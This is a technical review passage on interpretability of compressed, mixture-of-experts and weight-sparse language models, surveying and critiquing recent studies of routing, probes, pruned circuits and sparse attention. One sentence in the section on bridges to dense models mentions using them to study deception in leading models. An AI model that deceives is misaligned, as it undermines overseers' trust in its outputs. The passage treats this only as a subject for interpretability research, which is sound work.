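Rare facts suffered most here, although both Duan and Borobia and colleagues found that rarely active features survive compression better than common ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests an explanation. It found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define, possibly because a single blurred feature is enough to produce a word while a definition needs many at once. This is still a hypothesis, since the paper did not examine the models' internal representations.

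### Hidden internals and altered internals

A fused kernel does not expose the attention weights, but the model and its input still determine them. An investigator can recompute them in eager mode and check that the outputs match to within rounding. Any explanation of the model from before the switch to the fused kernel still applies.

An investigator can't recover the internals of a quantized or pruned model by running the original, because the two compute different functions. The investigator has to load the compressed weights and study that model afresh. At 8 bits, the language-model results suggest that spot checks of the features in use may be enough, but EfficientNet-B0's maps show that relying on spot checks isn't safe for every network. At 4 bits, a circuit found in the original is only a hypothesis about the compressed model until someone repeats the patching on the compressed model.

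Rounding activations also causes a problem for gradient methods. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, as it is for the choice of tokens in learned sparse attention. Software commonly substitutes the gradient of a step that leaves activations unchanged, so the resulting heatmap partly describes that substitute. Deletion tests and activation patching avoid this problem because they run the quantized model itself.

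Some kernels change the model's internal values as well as hiding them. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes a fused kernel that rounds the attention probabilities to 4 bits as it computes them. Recomputing them with eager attention at full precision would return an unrounded matrix that the model never used, so the recomputation has to reproduce the rounding.

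## Are models that route tokens to experts easier or harder to understand?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with a group of experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Most of the model's weights are therefore unused for any given token. This leaves an investigator less computation to follow for each token, but they also have to explain why the router chose those experts.

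### The router and the weighted sum

For a token with vector x, the router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. The layer keeps the experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights, usually with a softmax. Its output is

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight, which is zero for every expert that wasn't selected. Some models add shared experts that run for every token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, define routing sparsity as the ratio of active experts to all experts, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing.

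Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. One layer therefore has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of experts, far too many to study separately.

The selection is also discontinuous. Suppose a layer runs the two experts with the highest scores, which are 2 and 1, and their outputs are 1 and 4. The softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 1.81. A third expert has a score of 0.99 and an output of −4. If its score rises just past 1, it replaces the second expert and the layer's output drops to about −0.34. Before the switch, the third expert's score had no effect on the output, so the gradient with respect to that score was zero and could not be used to predict the drop.

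Jumps in a real model are usually smaller because the lowest-ranked expert selected has little weight. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lowest of the eight weights averages 0.074 and the highest 0.231. But each switch also changes the input to later routers, which may then switch experts too.

### Less competition for neurons

The argument that routing makes a network easier to understand starts from superposition, in which the same neurons represent several concepts. Concepts interfere with each other only if they share neurons, so concepts in different experts can't interfere. An idle expert also uses no computation, which reduces the pressure for rarely used neurons to represent several concepts.

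Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. In one comparison, each network had six numbers to store 20 features. A dense network (one without experts) stored 10. A network that split its six numbers evenly among three experts stored 8.

They measure superposition by the number of features per dimension. For a network with experts, this is

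(1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W_e‖² / m

where k is the number of experts that run, m is the number of dimensions in each expert and p_e is how often the router uses expert e. The term ‖W_e‖² adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions in that expert, which roughly counts the features it stores. If every stored feature had length one and the router used the three experts equally, the two networks above would score 10/6 = 1.67 and 8/6 = 1.33. Values above 1 mean that features share dimensions.

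The main experiment used 100 features and 20 dimensions, arranged as one dense network, 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser networks are more monosemantic, by which they mean that the networks have less superposition. The word usually means that a neuron responds to only one concept. Two features at right angles don't interfere, but both may be spread over the same two neurons, so neither neuron responds to only one concept.

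The experiment doesn't isolate routing sparsity either. The networks used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the share of experts active stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 while the experts became smaller and more numerous. In a separate set of tiny networks, Chaudhari and colleagues lowered that share from 1 to as little as 1/3 and again found less superposition, but those networks also grew in total size.

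The paper describes p_e both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average routing weight, so it is unclear which one the formula uses. The probabilities sum to k and the weights sum to 1, so using the weights would make the result k times too small. Because k rose from 1 to 2 to 5 as the number of experts grew, this error alone could produce a downward trend. It would not affect the comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts, because k was 1.

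The dense network reconstructed its input more accurately than the networks with experts at every level of feature sparsity, because its greater superposition let it store more features. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the number of experts grew.

### Probing for single neurons

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 language models, six with experts and six dense. They chose 58 concepts, such as "verb", "inside a fraction in LaTeX" (a typesetting language), "function call" and "contains a digit", and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. They then measured how many neurons a simple classifier, called a probe, needed to recognize the concept:

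1. For each neuron, calculate its average activation on examples and on non-examples, and take the difference.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, where k is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64.
3. Train a linear classifier on those k activations using three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.

If the classifier works well with one neuron (k = 1), the concept has something close to its own neuron. Herbst and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In the models with experts, classifiers using one neuron often scored close to the best result at any k. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and partly caught up as k rose.

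OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token, scored clearly higher than the dense OLMo-7B. The two models are about the same size, so the total number of weights can't explain the advantage. Scores also rose with sparser routing. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 25% of its experts per token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

### Choosing the best of thousands of experts

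These scores come from the best part of each model. For every concept and every k, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of a dense model and on each expert of the others, then reported the best one. The number of candidates varies enormously:

| Model | Experts run per layer | Routing sparsity | Layers | Candidates per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | – | 32 | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 32 | 256 |
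| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.125 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.0625 | 48 | 6,144 |

A good result is more likely to occur by chance in a larger pool, and in these models the pool grows as routing becomes sparser. The probes for each expert also have fewer test tokens, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If routing were even, an expert in Qwen3 would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test.

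Suppose every probe in both kinds of model had a true accuracy of 80 per cent. If their errors were independent, the best of 6,144 probes with 78 test tokens each would typically score about 95 per cent, while the best of 32 probes with 1,250 test tokens each would score about 82 per cent. The real probes differ in quality and their errors are not independent, so this doesn't show that luck produced the result. But Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, which suggests that they picked the best expert by the same scores they reported.

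The router's filter can also raise scores by changing the mix of tokens an expert receives. If 90 per cent of those tokens are closing brackets, a closing-bracket classifier that always answers "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Even with balanced classes, the router may have removed the tokens that are hardest to tell apart. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. Using this filter is reasonable when the aim is to interpret an expert in a running model, since an investigator can see the routing too, but the resulting scores don't show that the neurons themselves are cleaner.

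Mixtral and Qwen3 differ in more than routing sparsity. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768, and Herbst and colleagues ran Mixtral with 8-bit weights. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of an already trained network, which would make them more similar to one another.

A better test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with balanced classes, and give the dense model the same filtered tokens. The advantage of single neurons in experts may well hold up under this test, since it appears across all four categories of concept. The evidence for the trend with routing sparsity is weaker, because no comparison changes only the ratio.

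### One label for a whole expert

If the neurons in an expert are clean and the router sends it related tokens, one sentence might describe the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tried to find such a description for every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they ranked passages by the largest value of g_i‖E_i(x)‖, the size of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of the top passages, along with the words the expert promoted, and wrote a label. In a second run, the language model judged which of 20 new passages fitted the label. Ten of these came from the expert's own top passages and ten from the top passages of other experts.

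Most labels scored above 0.8, and many for Qwen3 scored above 0.9. They include chemical suffixes such as "-amine", closing brackets in LaTeX and the administrative geography of Iran. Some labels were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer got the label "achievement and overcoming verbs", which fitted only one in ten of its test passages because the expert also responded before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

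To check whether each expert's label predicted its effect, the researchers wrote sentences with a trigger word and a target word. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate a certain expert, which should then raise the score of "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each and ranked all experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80 per cent of the time.

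The comparison is good evidence that the labels predict routing. Ranking in the top eight shows little beyond that, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so almost any selected expert that raises the target's score will rank there. Herbst and colleagues call the check causal, but they calculated only an expert's direct contribution, which leaves out any effect through later layers, and didn't remove or replace the expert.

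*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, and the labels did much worse in its harder test. The test drew positive passages from everything the router sent to an expert, not just the passages where the expert was most active. Only 15 per cent of the test passages were positive, and the judge had stricter instructions. The labels scored 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. Answering "yes" to everything would score 0.26 in this test and 0.67 in the balanced one, so scores should be compared with the baseline for their own test, not directly across tests. On OLMoE, a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.342, higher than the labels.

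Lasy and colleagues' own method scored 0.602 and 0.492. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the 45 features that best predict when the router will choose an expert, then has a language model describe them together. The improvement suggests that a single theme covers an expert's strongest activations but misses many of its more typical ones.

### Subject, token or task

Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. Some have found experts that activate mostly for one subject, such as code. *Mixtral of Experts* reports no obvious pattern by topic, and *OpenMoE* concludes that routing depends on the token and not its context.

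Part of the disagreement comes from differences between layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. Wang and colleagues saw the same change in gpt-oss-20b when they put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in program code. The first layer routed the word to largely the same experts in both contexts, and later layers routed it to increasingly different ones.

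Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing a bracket, rather than broad subjects. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence for their proposal. But using finer clusters tends to raise this measure for any expert, because merging clusters removes differences between their members and never creates new ones. The examples of narrow experts are better evidence than the increase.

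Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert combines many unrelated specialties. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features for an expert with one subject should fall in one cluster, while a random set would cover about 17. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both preprocessor commands in C and "spices and herbs". Code and spices seldom occur together, so combining them could be efficient for the same reason as superposition in neurons.

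Training may also encourage this mixing. Developers usually penalize a router that overloads some experts and underuses others. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep the load even.

Zhuo and colleagues found much clearer specialization among the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of a layer. That output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so each feature's activation splits exactly into one contribution per expert plus a constant. In layer 30, the top expert for a feature supplied on average 51 per cent of its positive contributions. Across the whole corpus, only one or two experts had a share of at least a fifth for 85 per cent of features. Labels based on these features describe one expert as handling Java and Android and another as handling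 web pages.

This contradicts Lasy and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A feature can depend on one expert while that expert serves thousands of other features, and by Zhuo and colleagues' figures the average expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,000. Lasy and colleagues asked what makes the router select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues asked what the expert contributes once it runs. An expert selected for many reasons could still make its largest contributions in one area. The models also differ, with 32 or 64 experts per layer in one study and 128 in the other. Nobody has run both methods on the same layer.

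Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for neurons that specialise in particular subjects. They scored each neuron by the size of the vector it adds to the output, including its expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25 per cent for each kind of text. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15 to 24 per cent. Removing a subject's top neurons confirmed that the models relied on them.

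The neurons specific to one subject were spread unevenly over mixed experts. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held 66 to 83 per cent of these neurons, and the router tended to select those experts for that subject. This explains how a count of selected experts can show a preference for mathematics even though no expert is purely mathematical. Labelling whole experts by subject would therefore misdescribe much of what they do.

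### Why routing patterns can still mislead

The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang and colleagues therefore treat specialization as a product of how the model arranges its vectors, and argue that specialization is at least as hard to understand as that arrangement. However, tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores.

The study recorded which experts ran on written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions by one language model to different problems. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began generating its answer to the question, so an audit that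 recorded routing only while the model processed its prompt would have missed the difference.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, suggest following the sequence of top-ranked experts through several layers instead of studying one expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning shared a path through nine layers.

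A token's top-choice expert in each layer forms a path, and nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. Tokens that share a path are probably similar, since they have the same top choice in all nine layers. Paths look easier to interpret than experts, but there are far too many to catalogue, and each path leaves out the other three experts that ran in every layer.

### Tracing a circuit through the router

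An investigator can trace a router's choice back to earlier parts of the network fairly directly. The score of expert i is the dot product of a learned vector r_i with the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the score also splits into one term per component, as long as the investigator holds the scaling from normalization constant:

score_i = r_i · h₀ + r_i · attention₁ + r_i · MLP₁ + …

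To explain why the router chose expert A over expert B, one can replace r_i with the difference r_A − r_B and see which terms favoured A. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of decomposition recursively to trace how earlier components influence later routers, but warns that such attribution differs from causal sensitivity. A component may supply most of an expert's score even if the router would have chosen that expert without it.

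Common circuit-tracing tools leave out the router. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a more readable network trained to imitate their outputs, and graphs how the transcoder's features influence each other. The software package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* offers a transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. This transcoder replaces the whole expert layer, so the graph can show which features led to an answer but not which experts the router chose or why.

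*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead built a few graphs from the neurons inside experts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, influence was spread very unequally among a layer's experts, with a Gini index of 0.92 (0 means equal shares, and values near 1 mean that very few experts have almost all the influence). The index would have been 0.62 if each node's influence had been divided evenly among the active experts. A circuit may therefore need fewer experts than the router selects, although the same graphs showed signs that single experts handle several unrelated concepts.

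The discontinuity is a problem for predicting what would happen if an expert were replaced. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B while the models answered multiple-choice questions. They measured the change in the score gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, then compared it with predictions from first and second derivatives.

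To find the source of the errors, they repeated the replacements with the later layers forced to keep their original experts. The average prediction error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. The replacements still had more than 90 per cent of their usual average effect, so the errors didn't shrink merely because there was less to predict. When the later routers were free to switch experts, taking derivatives at 20 points instead of 5 barely helped. This is clear evidence that the gradient-based predictions fail because of the switches, not because of some other complexity in the network.

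If the router's selection of experts is held fixed, a mixture-of-experts model can be analysed much like a dense one. The result describes the computation for those experts only, and can't show what would happen if the router selected others.

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the later switches from recorded router scores and expert outputs, including the outputs of experts that did not run. On one set of questions, it cut the error by 60 per cent for Qwen and 47 per cent for Gemma. When they used it to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of replacements in Qwen, it found 79 per cent of the true top five, compared with 63 per cent for derivatives alone. However, the predictor currently takes more computation than getting the exact answer by making the replacements and running the model.

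## What does it cost to make a network sparse so that people can read it?

A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its weights for any given token, but inside each expert almost every neuron still connects to every number in the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained so that most weights are exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with few enough connections for a person to follow. Engineers usually make networks sparse to save computation, but these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use.

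### Training with mostly zeros

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, which the paper calls channels. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

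This limit discourages superposition, because a neuron needs many weights to read a concept spread over many channels. The limit applies throughout the network, whereas an earlier method described by Barez and colleagues changed only the activation function, so that neurons competed and a few specialised in single concepts. But many other concepts stayed compressed in the weakly active neurons, and the next normalization layer could amplify them again.

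To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each node of a circuit is one neuron, one attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

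For each task, a pruning algorithm learns an on/off switch for every node by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text, whatever the input (mean ablation). The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer.

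### Twelve nodes that close a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quote. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so this token attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which determines the closing quote.

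For example, suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and each of the 20 other tokens gets 0. The softmax gives the quote a weight of 148/168, or 0.88. If the quote's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens have values of zero, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88. The final layer uses the sign to predict the matching quote.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An investigator could therefore list all of these parts' connections, which would be impractical in a dense model. The description is also nearly accurate outside the task. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all the training text, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they removed the query.

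Other circuits are messier. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out further components with another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

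Still, the bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about the whole model. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

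### How much smaller are the circuits?

On average across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Gao and colleagues also checked that the circuits are sufficient, since the model still performs the tasks when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average, and necessary, since performance collapses when only the nodes in the circuit are fixed.

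Counting edges favours sparse models, however. If ten neurons in a dense model each read from the same ten channels, they have 100 edges, while the same 20 nodes in a weight-sparse model might have only ten. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but a circuit with 16 times fewer edges doesn't necessarily have 16 times fewer nodes.

The results also show a trade-off between capability, measured by the loss on the training text, and interpretability, measured by the average number of edges in a circuit. With the total size of the model fixed, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model does better on both measures, because training can place the same number of connections in more ways. Widening the model therefore recovers some of the lost capability, but the resulting model is larger and most of its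 weights are zero. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest language models.

### Why scattered zeros save so little time

A matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications, but graphics processors are poor at skipping the rest. They get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

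A block can be skipped only if all its weights are zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are placed at random, a block of 128 by 128 weights contains about 16 of them. The chance that it contains none is about one in 13 million, so the processor has to fetch and multiply practically every block. It can instead look up each nonzero weight separately on its slower units, but Gao and colleagues found this worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. They also tried Nvidia's two-in-four pattern, but it generally fell short of doubling the speed.

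Training requires extra computation and memory. The procedure computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, before deciding which to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them, and the early part of training uses a nearly dense network. Gao and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these demands, but they prioritised research speed over efficient software, so the factor of 100 to 1,000 isn't a fixed limit. They don't expect the gap to close, though, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, leaving less space for the units.

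Software can exploit inactive neurons more easily than zeros scattered among the weights, because each active neuron in a model with dense weights needs a whole row or column of a matrix, which a processor can fetch in one piece. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with dense weights in which more than 99 per cent of the neurons in the MLPs are inactive for a typical token. Even with specialised software, the models ran at most 20.5 per cent faster. One reason is that the first of the three matrix multiplications in each MLP determines which neurons are active, so the model has to carry it out in full.

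### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A circuit could pass the sufficiency test, with the rest of the model switched off, by a method that the full model never uses. Drori (2026) found several cases of this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories.

Drori counted nodes instead of edges and still found smaller circuits in the weight-sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, which was to choose between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The main result therefore held up fairly well, but the circuits themselves did not:

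- Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a boy must continue with "is" and one about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.
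- One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model.

The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. On sentences with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81 per cent on average. Those circuits evidently used the shortcut, and the full model can't have been relying on it.

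Normalization contributes to the problem. Switching off most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization layer scales up whatever remains, and a few weak nodes can then decide the prediction. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful, so the results don't show how often the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. However, Gao and colleagues concede that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which irrelevant nodes take values from random training text instead of their average. The necessity test doesn't establish that a circuit is faithful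 either, because a node can be essential to the full model but do something different there than in the circuit. The failures on long lists are better evidence of faithfulness, since Gao and colleagues predicted them from a circuit and then observed them in the unpruned model.

A comment under Drori's post proposes a stricter form of pruning, in which an adversary would choose which discarded nodes to switch off to maximize the loss. This would prevent a circuit from depending on a particular combination of nodes being switched off.

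### Reading single weights

Another way to test whether weight-sparse models are easier to read requires no pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

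To score a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not, and measured how much of the increase in loss each restoration reversed. The score is the smaller of the fraction reversed in the first case and one minus the fraction reversed in the second. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it reverses 0.0008 of that where the rule applies and 0.0002 elsewhere, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on ten new samples of text and applied to no more than half of all positions.

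| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | General text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of readable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model, partly because removing a single weight from a dense model rarely has much effect, which leaves little for a rule to explain. That is a real obstacle to reading a dense model, and the result doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, and at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule.

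### Bridges to a dense model

People will keep using dense models, so Gao and colleagues tried to use a weight-sparse model to explain one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and placed a bridge between the two before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's activations, and a decoder that turns them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at a single bridge, for matching the dense model's predictions.

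The test used a four-layer dense model and the quote task. The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quote and measured how its value differs between single and double quotes. They translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations while it processed a string opened with a double quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second example, changing a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

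These are two examples with hand-picked channels in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. The results show that a change with a clear meaning in the sparse model can have the intended effect in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Some transfer is unsurprising because training made the two models' activations interchangeable. Gao and colleagues propose using bridges for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take far too much computation.

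It is hard even to tell whether a dense and a sparse model share a circuit without a bridge between them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model to choose the next step of a proof in the same logic problems. They compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The two shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than would be expected by chance. They seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

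### Penalising attention links in an existing model

Training a readable model from scratch takes the most compute, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) modified existing models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They kept the weights dense and removed links between tokens. Attention built for speed also leaves out tokens, but their aim was to leave as few links as possible for a person to examine.

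Each pair of tokens gets a gate, A_ij, which is either 0 or 1. The probability that it is open is σ(q_i · k_j), where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A dot product of 4 opens the gate 98 per cent of the time, and one of −4 only 2 per cent. The layer computes

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

so a closed gate removes a link entirely. The gate acts after the softmax, which means that, unlike in ordinary attention, a token can also attend to nothing. The training objective is

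minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

where E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l, CE is the loss on predicting the next token, and τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. A multiplier adjusts the balance automatically. While the loss is below τ, the pressure to close gates grows, and when the loss rises above τ, accuracy takes priority again.

| | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | OLMo-7B |
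|---|---|---|
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The loss rose slightly, equivalent to about 2 per cent higher perplexity for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo, although the paper's abstract describes the original loss as retained. This penalty is tiny compared with that of weight-sparse training. In GPT-2, an average head keeps fewer than ten links in a text of 64 tokens, so most tokens attend to nothing in most heads.

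Draye and colleagues measured circuits by ranking the attention heads with activation patching and counting how many it took to explain 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. In a task that requires copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads. The sparse version needed 9, and these showed the clear pattern of induction heads. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

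The count of heads is better evidence than the count of links, because training closed more than 99 per cent of the gates and so left few links that a circuit in the sparse model could include. The comparison also used whichever patching method gave each model its smallest circuit, and it ranked the components separately for each sentence. A circuit that explains one sentence may not explain the task, although rankings averaged over many sentences gave largely consistent results.

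Fewer links also make it easier to trace how one feature influences another. Draye and colleagues looked at which attention heads carry information from "large" to the prediction "small" in response to the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours, because closed links have no effect and can be skipped.

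The method has two limits that weight-sparse training avoids. It leaves the MLPs dense, so their neurons may still represent several concepts each. It also changes the model, so the simple circuit belongs to the new version. The original GPT-2 used 61 heads for the copying task, and showing that nine can do it doesn't explain what the 61 were doing. The new version also doesn't avoid the main computation in attention, since it still has to compare every pair of tokens to set the gates.

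### Cheaper ways to get sparse weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, keep the original model but approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. An algorithm chooses the entries of A and B to minimise the error on activations from sample text, with a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero.

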